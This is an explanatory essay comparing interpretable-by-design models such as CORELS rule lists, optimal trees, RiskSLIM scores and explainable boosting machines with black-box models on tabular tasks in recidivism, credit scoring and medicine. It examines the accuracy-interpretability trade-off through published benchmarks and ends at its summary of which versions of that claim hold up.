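# Interpretable-by-design models versus black boxes, and what their record suggests for safety-constrained AI

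## What is an interpretable-by-design model, and how is one built?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models that a person can read. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, for instance to estimate a borrower's chance of default. For decades some researchers have held that readable formulas predict as well as unreadable ones on high-stakes problems such as credit, bail and clinical risk. But most of the research attention, money and use went to deep learning, which fits large neural networks whose workings nobody can follow step by step. This history bears on whether a system constrained for the sake of trust can compete with an unconstrained one. Developers of safety-constrained AI, meaning AI whose form, powers or permitted outputs people restrict in order to check or guarantee its behaviour, face the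 same question. Readable models are a useful precedent because researchers can write the constraint as a formula and measure its effect on performance.

### Tables, black boxes and explanations

The dispute is mainly about tabular data, in which each row is a case (such as a patient or a defendant) and each column is a named, meaningful feature such as age or income. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast this with raw data such as images, sound and text, in which a single pixel or word is of little use on its own. Unlike a rule about age, a rule about one pixel would mean nothing to anybody.

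A black box is a model whose workings are too complicated for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps them secret. Rudin (2018) distinguishes the two kinds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated, and publishing a network with millions of parameters would not make it understandable. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

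A model is interpretable by design when its builder constrains its form so that a person can follow how the deployed model itself reaches its predictions. The right constraint depends on the field. For tabular data it usually includes sparsity, meaning few conditions or terms, on the grounds that people can handle only about seven items at once. Rudin and colleagues add that the sparsest model is not always the most interpretable, since people distrust a very simple account of something they know is complicated.

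The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which gives a separate, approximate account of a black box after it has been trained. Rudin argues against relying on such explanations because they can't match the black box perfectly. If one did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may use different features to reach them. A model that is interpretable by design needs no separate explanation whose accuracy must be checked.

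Researchers often compare models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (one where the event happened) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, write AUC as a count over all pairs of one positive and one negative case. Suppose a model gave scores of 0.7 and 0.4 to two people whom the police later arrested, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three whom they did not. The person at 0.7 outranks all three people who were not arrested, and the person at 0.4 outranks two of them. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. AUC measures only ranking, so a model could halve every risk it reports and keep the same AUC. Builders of risk models therefore also check calibration, the match between the risks a model predicts and the rates at which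 the event occurs.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user tries in order. Rudin prints one that predicts whether the police will arrest a person within two years. In paraphrase it runs:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
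3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Three invented people illustrate how the rules apply. The first is a man of 19 with no prior offences. He fits the first rule, so the prediction is arrest. The second is a woman of 22 with two priors. The first rule does not cover her but the second does, so the prediction is again arrest. The third is a man of 40 with three priors. He is too old for the first two rules, and the third requires more than three priors, so the last line applies and the prediction is no arrest.

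A reader can see just as easily what would change each result. A 19-year-old woman with a clean record would get the opposite prediction from the 19-year-old man, solely because of her sex. The 22-year-old woman would get "no arrest" at 24, and the 40-year-old man would get "arrest" if he had a fourth prior. A lawyer could dispute any of these rules in court without hiring a statistician.

An official might have written such a list from experience, but an algorithm named CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned it from data. The data are 6,907 records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed CORELS to find the list that minimises

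R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The training cases are the past cases from which the computer learns. The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule, so with λ = 0.01 the three-rule list above has a total penalty of 0.03. At that setting, a longer list is chosen only if each extra rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point, which on the Florida records means about 69 more people classified correctly. A smaller λ permits longer lists, but Angelino and colleagues found that these varied more from one sample of the data to another.

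Finding the minimum is the hard part. Angelino and colleagues turned 13 yes-or-no features of the Florida data into about 122 candidate conditions. Because order matters in a rule list, these conditions allow about 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of ten, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

CORELS uses branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and keeps the best complete list found so far. Once a rule applies to a person, later rules can't change that person's prediction, so the early rules' mistakes are permanent. The share of all cases they misclassify, plus λ for each rule already in place, is therefore a lower bound on the objective of every list that begins the same way. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.36. If the first two rules already misclassify 35 per cent of all cases, the lower bound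 is 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. No list that starts with those rules can beat 0.36, so CORELS discards all of them, which can be millions of lists. If the bound were 0.355, CORELS would still discard the longer lists, because another rule adds at least 0.01 and brings the total to at least 0.365.

Further bounds remove more of the search:

- A rule that captures less than a share λ of the cases cannot belong to the best list. Deleting it would save λ and add fewer errors than that.
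- Two beginnings with the same rules in a different order capture the same people. CORELS keeps only the better order, and without this step its designers could not solve most problems of reasonable size.
- Where people have identical recorded features but different outcomes, every possible model errs on at least the smaller group, which raises the floor.

Once CORELS has examined or discarded every possible beginning of a list, the completed search proves that the best list it found is optimal. In the experiments, it generally found that list in seconds and took about ten minutes to prove it optimal. The proof covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ, so it cannot rule out that a better feature was missing from the table.

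A decision tree is similar to a rule list but more flexible. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Since the 1980s, programs such as CART (Classification and Regression Trees) have mostly built trees greedily. They pick the split that looks best at that point, do the same within each resulting group, and trim the tree afterwards. They never go back to fix a bad early split, and the user cannot tell how far the tree falls short of the best one.

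*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) replaced the greedy procedure with a full search. Its algorithm, GOSDT, minimises error plus λ times the number of leaves. It divides the task into smaller tasks of the same kind, because the best tree for a group of people is either a single leaf or a split followed by the best tree for each of the two resulting groups. For each group, GOSDT stores an upper and a lower bound on the best tree's objective. The upper bound starts as the objective of a single leaf that predicts the group's more common outcome. The lower bound starts as λ plus the unavoidable error on people with identical features but different outcomes.

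GOSDT then reduces the search in two ways. First, it identifies a group by its members, regardless of the questions that led to it. "Under 25, then more than three priors" selects the same people as "more than three priors, then under 25", so GOSDT solves that group only once. Second, whenever the bounds on a small group tighten, it updates the bounds on the larger groups that contain it and drops any split whose lower bound is worse than a known solution. When the two bounds for the whole dataset meet, the tree is optimal. If the user stops early, the remaining gap shows how much improvement is still possible.

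In their survey, Rudin and colleagues illustrate the gain with Monk 2, a classic test dataset. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4 per cent of new cases correctly, while GOSDT produced one with 9 leaves that classified 73.2 per cent correctly. This is one example, and two of them had helped develop GOSDT.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a short list of conditions, each worth a small whole number of points, and the total corresponds to a risk. Doctors have used such systems for decades. CHADS₂, which Ustun and Rudin reproduce, estimates the risk of stroke. It assigns one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, being 75 or older and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Totals from 0 to 6 correspond to risks from 1.9 to 18.2 per cent. A woman of 78 with hypertension and diabetes could add up her own score of three points,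 which corresponds to a risk of 5.9 per cent. An earlier stroke would raise her score to five points and her risk to 12.5 per cent.

A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS₂. Others fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a fractional weight, and then round the weights. Rounding can go badly wrong. Three features with weights of 0.4 would each round to zero, although a patient with all three should have 1.2 points. Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best whole numbers. In the version that Rudin gives, each feature j has points bⱼ, which must be an integer from −10 to 10. Written out with outcomes marked as plus or minus one, the task is to minimise

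(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of features with nonzero points).

Here n is the number of training cases, sᵢ is the total score of person i, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first term, the logistic loss, penalizes confident mistakes. A score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the event happened and about 3.05 if it did not. The second term again penalizes length, but λ now weighs the number of features against logistic loss instead of the share of people misclassified. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)) converts a total score s to a risk, so −2 points means 12 per cent, 0 means 50 per cent and 1 means 73 per cent.

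With 21 possible values per feature, 20 features allow about 3 × 10²⁶ scoring systems. RiskSLIM narrows the search with cutting planes. The logistic loss is a bowl-shaped surface that is slow to compute because it requires a pass through all the data. The algorithm approximates this surface with a few flat planes that touch it from below, and finds the whole-number solution that minimizes the approximation. It then computes the true loss at that solution and adds a new plane there to improve the approximation. Because the approximation is never above the true loss, its minimum gives a lower bound on the best possible loss, while the best solution found so far gives an upper bound. When the two bounds meet, that solution is provably the best.

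Older cutting-plane methods stalled on such problems because they solved the whole-number problem again after adding each plane, and each round took longer than the last. Ustun and Rudin instead add the planes during a single branch-and-bound search, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of cases.

The proof of optimality helps a builder work out why a score predicts badly. With a hand-made score, the builder cannot tell whether the method was poor or the requirements were too strict. If the score is provably optimal, the problem is the requirements. A hospital can also compute the best score with and without a given requirement to see how much that requirement worsens predictions.

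### Additive models

Points suit features with a natural cut-off. Age and blood oxygen have none, and for them a generalised additive model (GAM) keeps more of the information. A GAM adds up one separately plotted curve per feature, sometimes with a few two-feature terms:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁,₂(x₁, x₂).

In this formula, β₀ is a constant, each f that takes one feature is a curve, and g is a fixed conversion between outcomes and scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same logistic formula as in RiskSLIM converts the score into a probability. The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) recounts.

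Each curve depends on only one feature, so a builder can plot it. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) includes a plot of this kind for the P/F ratio, a measure of blood oxygenation, from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. A doctor can find a patient's value on the horizontal axis and read off how much it raises or lowers the score. Builders usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the population. Otherwise the heights would be arbitrary, because a constant could be moved from one curve to another without changing any prediction.

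Early GAMs used smooth mathematical curves. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves with boosted decision trees. Boosting adds many trees in sequence, each making a small correction to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees have long been the standard strong method for tabular data, but each tree may split on any combination of features, and the sum of hundreds of such trees is a black box. An EBM restricts each tree to one feature.

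*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training cycle. Suppose the first feature is age, and the first small tree raises the score by 0.8 for patients over 60 and lowers it by 0.3 for younger patients. The algorithm multiplies these corrections by a low learning rate, say 0.01, and adds 0.008 and −0.003 to the age curve. It then uses blood pressure to fit a tree to the remaining errors and adds an equally small step to the blood pressure curve. After the last feature, it returns to age, where the next tree may split at 72 and add a second step to the curve. After many rounds, the age curve is the sum of many trees. Because these trees all depend on age alone, they can be combined into one table that gives a score for each age.

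The learning rate is low so that the order of the features does not matter, according to *InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the software package of that name. Cycling through the features one at a time also limits the distortion that correlated features cause. A two-feature term is shown as a heatmap instead of a curve, and the builder adds only a few such terms.

To predict, the computer looks up one number per term and adds them. In a small example in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), the first feature contributes −0.36 and the second +0.13, which sum to −0.23. If the constant and the two-feature term were both zero, the predicted probability would be 44 per cent. The reader can see which feature lowered the score and by how much. An EBM with fifty curves is still harder to grasp as a whole than a three-rule list, because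 a person can check any one curve but cannot hold the whole model in mind. Rudin accordingly describes interpretability as a spectrum.

### What the constraint costs the builder

Training a neural network involves changing its weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. Rule lists, optimal trees and scoring systems can't be built this way, because a rule is either in the list or out of it, and the points in a score are whole numbers. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that always finishes in a reasonable time as the problem grows. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that optimal trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes, and the time often grows exponentially with the number of features. Numerical features make this worse. To treat income exactly, the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT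 needs a separate yes-or-no feature for each gap between neighbouring incomes in the data.

A later version of GOSDT, from *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), uses guesses from a boosted-tree model, itself a black box, to shorten the search for a readable tree. EBMs avoid the combinatorial search because boosting follows a gradient, but training them takes many passes through the features.

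Expert time is harder to measure. An expert has to decide what "readable" means in their field, and often revises the answer after seeing the first models. Even a small problem leaves many choices open. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) forecast bicycle hire from five features. They varied which features the EBM left out, how many two-feature terms it had, how finely it drew the curves, and which curves could only rise or only fall. This produced 92 distinct models with comparable predictive performance, and no formula determines which of them a manager would find clearest.

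A readable model also tends to expose errors in the data, which someone then has to fix. Rudin and colleagues say this delays the work but leads to a better model. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months building a scoring system by hand, adding, dropping and rounding variables. She also concedes that many organisations have no one trained to build interpretable models.

Of the resources needed to build an interpretable model, only training time has been measured at large scale. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 real regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, and seven on 79 real classification datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Some methods were tested on both tasks. For every method and dataset, they split the data in four different ways. They allowed up to 50 rounds of tuning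 within 100 minutes, then at most five minutes for the final training, on a single processor core. The study took more than 700,000 training runs.

IGANN, a GAM whose curves come from neural networks, was the slowest method to train in classification. GOSDT was second slowest, taking roughly a hundred times as long as ordinary decision trees, followed by EBMs and logistic regression. Ordinary trees were among the fastest. IGANN was also the slowest of the timed methods in regression. Billa and colleagues left symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, out of that comparison because they had set it to use its full time allowance.

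The study uses "interpretability tax" to mean the extra time that a sparser or more expressive interpretable model takes compared with a basic one, such as an ordinary tree or linear regression. It includes no black boxes, so it cannot show how much time interpretability adds relative to a neural network or gradient-boosted trees.

Whether longer training came with better predictions depended on the method. EBMs had the best predictive performance overall, clearly in regression and slightly in classification. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but predicted no better, and if anything slightly worse, so the result on Monk 2 looks atypical. The test setup also exaggerates some of the differences in training time, because IGANN would run faster on a graphics processor and EBM training can use several cores at once. Even so, every final training run had to fit into five minutes,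 which is very little compared with months of an expert's time.

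## Do such models match black boxes on high-stakes tables?

The slow training and months of expert work would be easier to justify if the finished model predicted as well as a black box. Many people believe it can't, because of the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, the idea that making a model interpretable necessarily reduces its accuracy.

Part of this belief is true by definition. Readable models are a subset of all possible models. With unlimited data, the best readable model for a given table can therefore equal the best model of any kind, but it can never beat it. The dispute is about the size of the difference:

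gap = error of the best readable model − error of the best model of any kind.

A court or hospital that uses an interpretable model will make more wrong decisions if black boxes are usually much more accurate, but it gains nothing by using a black box if the accuracy gap is usually close to zero.

### The claim and its versions

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped create the tree-building program CART. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two camps. Data modellers assume that a particular formula, often a linear one, produces the outcomes, and they estimate the numbers in it. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model only by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers but saw a drawback in their approach, which he called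 the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

As part of his evidence, Breiman compared single CART trees with random forests on ten datasets. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and combines their predictions by majority vote. On a letter-recognition dataset, the forest cut the error from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent. On a breast cancer dataset the error fell from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent, but on a diabetes dataset only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised researchers to pursue accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

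The comparison shows that forests beat greedily built trees, which is a narrower claim than the dilemma. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman seems to have counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. That would leave out GAMs, which can let the risk fall steeply in a person's twenties and then level off, whereas a linear model has to change the risk by the same amount for every year of age. Breiman also had no computer that could search for an optimal tree, so he could not have known how much of a CART tree's error came from CART's greedy method of building it.

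In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in a call for proposals on explainable AI. Its chart arranged learning methods from accurate and opaque to readable and inaccurate. Rudin objects that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also asks whether it would be fair to judge interpretable models by comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. The chart spread anyway, and a widely read review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), printed its own "tentative" version while agreeing that more complex models are not inherently more accurate.

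Rudin's claim that simple models match complex ones has varied in strength. In the essay that attacked the DARPA chart, she wrote that complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference in performance when the data are structured and well preprocessed and the features are meaningful. In her later slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she went further, saying that most methods are equally accurate on tabular data, "including sparse models". By 2025 she had limited the claim to most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, meaning outcomes that vary in ways the recorded features cannot predict, and she granted that huge neural networks dominate work on images and language. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she gave loan decisions, criminal risk and "a lot of different healthcare problems"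 as examples.

Rudin also makes a stronger remark in the essay. She allows that some high-stakes application might require a complete black box, but writes, "As of yet, I have not encountered such an application". This remark describes one researcher's experience, though wide. It is also hard to refute, because she lets the definition of interpretability vary with the field and counts some partly readable image networks as interpretable. A table on which gradient-boosted trees beat every GAM would contradict the bold sentence in the slides but not this remark.

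She also argues that readable models help during development. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Engineers who could read the simple models spotted mistakes in the records, and correcting these improved the predictions by much more. A benchmark with fixed data doesn't measure this benefit. But a black box can also train on the corrected records, so the argument supports using a readable model during development more clearly than it supports deploying one.

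### Recidivism

In the most famous test, Rudin compared COMPAS, the risk tool that American courts use, with the three-rule CORELS list on records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. The two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid used ProPublica's records of 7,214 Broward defendants to test predictions of which defendants the police would arrest again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65.4 per cent of them. A logistic regression using only age and the total number of previous convictions was right about 66.8 per cent of defendants outside its training data. A support vector machine, an opaque method that can draw curved boundaries between the two groups, used seven features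 and was right about 65.2 per cent.

The COMPAS result is weaker evidence about black boxes than its fame suggests. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box because it is secret, not because it is too complicated. Matching it with simple models shows that secrecy did not make it more accurate, but leaves open whether a short list of rules can match the best model that a computer can learn. The rule list and the two-feature regression also had an advantage because they learned from Broward records, while COMPAS was designed for use in many places. The support vector machine is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same defendants, and it did no better than the regression.

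The Broward labels record arrests rather than crimes, so every model here partly predicts whom the police will arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found a processing error. ProPublica had required two full years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but not for people with one, which kept too many of the rearrested in the data and raised their share from about 36 to 45 per cent. A model that always predicts "no arrest" is right 55 per cent of the time at the inflated rate but 64 per cent at the corrected one, so an accuracy of 66 per cent is less impressive than it first appears. The published accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well any of these tools would work in practice. The error matters less for comparisons among models trained on the same records, but it probably gave those models an advantage over COMPAS, which could not adapt to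 the inflated rate.

Studies of other populations give the claim firmer support. Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013), in *Which Method Predicts Recidivism Best?*, used Dutch conviction histories to predict general, violent and sexual reoffending. They found no real advantage for modern machine learning over logistic regression and a similar classical method, and neither researcher had an interpretable algorithm to promote. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, studied American prisoners released in 1994, using several definitions of reoffending. Their optimised scoring systems predicted about as accurately as the black boxes, but CART and a similar greedy tree program did not produce models that were both accurate and readable. So even in the field where the claim is strongest, whether a readable model matches black boxes depends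 on which method the builder chooses.

### Credit

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The company released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 features taken from credit records. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but her team entered a readable model.

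Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the design. They first cut each feature into intervals, so that "external risk estimate" became a set of conditions such as "below 64" and "below 71", each worth some points. They then sorted the features into ten groups with a common meaning, such as delinquency or length of credit history. Each group k has a small model of its own, which converts its points into a probability of default:

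rₖ = σ(bₖ + sum of the points in group k), where σ is the logistic formula that RiskSLIM also uses to turn scores into risks.

A second layer combines the ten probabilities into the final risk:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀).

The constants bₖ and b set the starting levels, and the weights α, which cannot be negative, determine how much each group counts. Where lenders expect a feature to move risk in one direction, the builders also forbade negative points, so a worse record of late payment can never improve an applicant's score. A loan officer can inspect any of the ten groups and check the addition.

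Chen and colleagues compared this model with a range of others using tenfold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They gave the standard methods the features in two forms, as FICO supplied them and divided into intervals. The table shows some of the resulting AUCs.

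| Model | Original features | Features cut into intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | not applicable | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | not applicable | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single CART tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The additive model classified 73.8 per cent of borrowers correctly, compared with 73.2 per cent for XGBoost. Rudin's slides give the same result in rounded form, with 73 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.80 for the best black boxes.

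Preparing the features mattered more than choosing between an interpretable model and a black box. Cutting the features into intervals raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030 and that of XGBoost by 0.018, while the best additive model and the best black box differed by only 0.006. The intervals probably helped in part because FICO coded missing values as −7, −8 and −9, which a linear model treats as very low quantities unless someone separates them out. The black boxes also gained, which supports the point that they can use what the builders of interpretable models learn about the data.

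This pattern also explains much of the disagreement in the credit literature. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) presents the trade-off as real for lenders and cites a large 2015 benchmark in which tree ensembles predicted better than logistic regression. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, modellers at Wells Fargo, wrote in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) that machine learning typically beats traditional parametric models, especially with many cases and features. In the FICO results, XGBoost likewise beats logistic regression by 0.011 on the original features, but the lead disappears when the regression gets better features. Liu and colleagues' experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because they used simulated data and compared only random forests, boosted trees and neural networks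 with one another.

FICO came to a similar view of its main product, the US credit score. In a post about applying machine learning to the score, it wrote that highly predictive models need not be black boxes, "at least not in credit scoring". The company sells transparent scores, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has far more credit data than any academic.

One weakness of the competition result is that the team that compared the models had built the winning one in the table, and people tend to tune their own model more carefully than its rivals. Another is that FICO had already screened the applicants for high risk, and about half of them defaulted. Every model has trouble telling good borrowers from bad among such similar people, which may hide differences that would appear across all applicants.

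The third weakness is the sample size. With 10,000 borrowers and an accuracy of about 73 per cent, each model's accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. Testing every model on the same borrowers makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a finding of "no significant difference" could still miss a true difference of half a point. That difference would matter to a lender with a million applicants, because it amounts to 5,000 more wrong predictions.

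Not every readable entry predicted well. A team from IBM won first prize with a six-question model that had an accuracy of 71.8 per cent and an AUC of only 0.62, according to Rudin's slides. It could win because FICO scored the finalists on how useful their explanations were to a data scientist and how quickly the data scientist could work through them. The additive model received a separate recognition award.

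### Medicine

Clinical researchers had been comparing logistic regression with machine learning for years before the dispute about black boxes became prominent. In *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies containing 282 comparisons and judged whether the design of each comparison was likely to favour one side. A study could introduce such a bias by, for example, tuning the machine-learning model on the test data or giving the two models different features.

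Machine learning's apparent advantage over logistic regression came from comparisons with a high risk of bias. In those 137 comparisons, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the logit scale that the reviewers used, which would mean an AUC of about 0.81 where logistic regression had 0.75. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero.

The review is limited evidence for the present question. Half of the studies had no more than about 1,250 patients, and flexible models need many cases to perform well. The reviewers also counted single classification trees as machine learning, which lowers the group's average because these trees, though readable, often predict poorly. Even in the fair comparisons, the estimated difference of zero had a wide interval, from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale. For a model scoring 0.75, that is a range of roughly 0.71 to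 0.78.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test for one condition in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 telephone survey of 442,067 Americans, of whom 5.7 per cent said a doctor had once told them they had had a heart attack, and trained ten kinds of model to pick these people out from their other answers. Before fitting any models, they declared that they would count the EBM as no worse than a rival if it came within 0.005 of the rival's AUC, a difference of five misranked pairs in every thousand.

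With 37 features, the EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430. CatBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, reached 0.8439, XGBoost 0.8430 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The best of the newer pretrained tabular networks reached 0.8440. The EBM met the declared standard against all nine of the other models. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, the AUCs changed by no more than 0.002.

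Including two further columns changed the AUC far more than the choice of model did. Earlier studies of this survey, which reported AUCs of about 0.89, had included a past diagnosis of coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Both often follow from a heart attack and so reveal the outcome being predicted. With these columns every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933, and without them every model lost about 0.05. A researcher who compared an EBM without the two columns to a black box with them would have wrongly inferred a large trade-off between interpretability and performance.

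The sample is large enough that the objection about small tables doesn't apply, at least for this task. But the task is easier to define than most clinical ones. The models recognise survivors who already know their diagnosis, and these results don't show that they can predict a first heart attack. AUC can also hide differences when cases are rare. The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter measure, which reflects how many of the people a model flags are real cases. On that measure, the EBM scored 0.263 and CatBoost 0.266. With the two telltale columns included, the EBM scored 0.421 and XGBoost 0.428. The black boxes' lead is small in both versions, but larger where the features carry more information about the outcome.

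### Many tables at once

Recidivism, home loans and one health survey are only a few problems, and researchers have reused the Broward and FICO tables many times. Testing on many datasets reduces the risk that the claim rests on a lucky choice of data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Several of the same researchers had reached that conclusion in a smaller comparison, *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (2022).

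The finding rules out only a strict trade-off, in which accuracy must fall whenever readability rises. A GAM may still do worse than the best black box on some tables. Kruschel's team also had a stake in the result. Three of its six members had helped to develop IGANN, which Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable generalized additive neural networks* and which was among the best GAMs in the comparison. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who compare methods while presenting a new one can bias the test without meaning to. Rudin sees the same problem among inventors of complex methods, who have reason to leave out strong simple baselines or tune them badly because journals tend to reject papers that report no gain.

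One way to avoid this problem is to look at results for a model in which the researchers had no stake. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) introduced a compact readable model and included EBMs only for comparison. Across 40 datasets, EBMs had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, ahead of LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees, at 0.9174. That lead came from the 16 artificial datasets; on the 24 real ones, LightGBM was slightly ahead, by 0.9094 to 0.9080. The new compact models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014, a modest loss but several times the gap between EBMs and boosted trees. The stronger claim that even sparse models lose nothing therefore has less support than the claim about additive models.

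The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled 143 papers and 430 datasets and found no significant average difference between GAMs and neural networks on any of three performance measures. Most of the networks were plain, older designs. Several studies have found that boosted trees beat such networks on tabular data, so matching them is a weaker result than matching XGBoost.

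Other recent tests found clear losses for interpretable models. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), XGBoost was more accurate than EBMs on all six datasets, by 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. However, these EBMs had only single-feature curves, without the two-feature terms that builders normally allow, and two of the tables had more than 4,000 columns, far more than the two dozen named features of a credit file. In *XNNTab* (2025), the gap varied widely between tables. On one dataset, logistic regression had an F1 score (averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.701 and XGBoost had 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree reached 0.844 on that second dataset, so most of the gap came from the regression's linearity, but the tree still trailed XGBoost by about 0.1.

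Black boxes have more room to outperform interpretable models when the task is to predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. An amount or a duration carries more information about each case, so a better method has more to learn from. Billa and colleagues found a sign of this among interpretable models. The ranking of methods was consistent in regression, but in yes-or-no classification it changed from table to table and the scores overlapped. EBMs also have a built-in limit, because no sum of one-feature and two-feature terms can exactly represent an effect in which three or more features act jointly. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) proposes a boosted model that is meant to go beyond pairs and remain interpretable.

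Black boxes are not always more accurate in regression, however. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), EBMs predicted the cost of each car insurance claim more accurately than XGBoost, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Which version survives

Breiman's dilemma described the tools of 2001 fairly well, and it still describes the choice between a CART tree and a random forest on many tables, but it isn't a general rule. Good methods also aren't all equally accurate on tabular data, because a table can record an outcome that is almost fully predictable but depends on many features at once.

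The claim that interpretable models match black boxes has good support for additive models predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When named features predict such an outcome only loosely, a carefully built GAM usually comes within about 0.005 of the best black box's AUC. The FICO table, the heart attack survey and the 24 real datasets all fit this description, and people other than the EBM's inventors ran the last two tests. Very short rule lists and scores have matched black boxes at predicting recidivism, but elsewhere they have more often been slightly less accurate, and sometimes much less.

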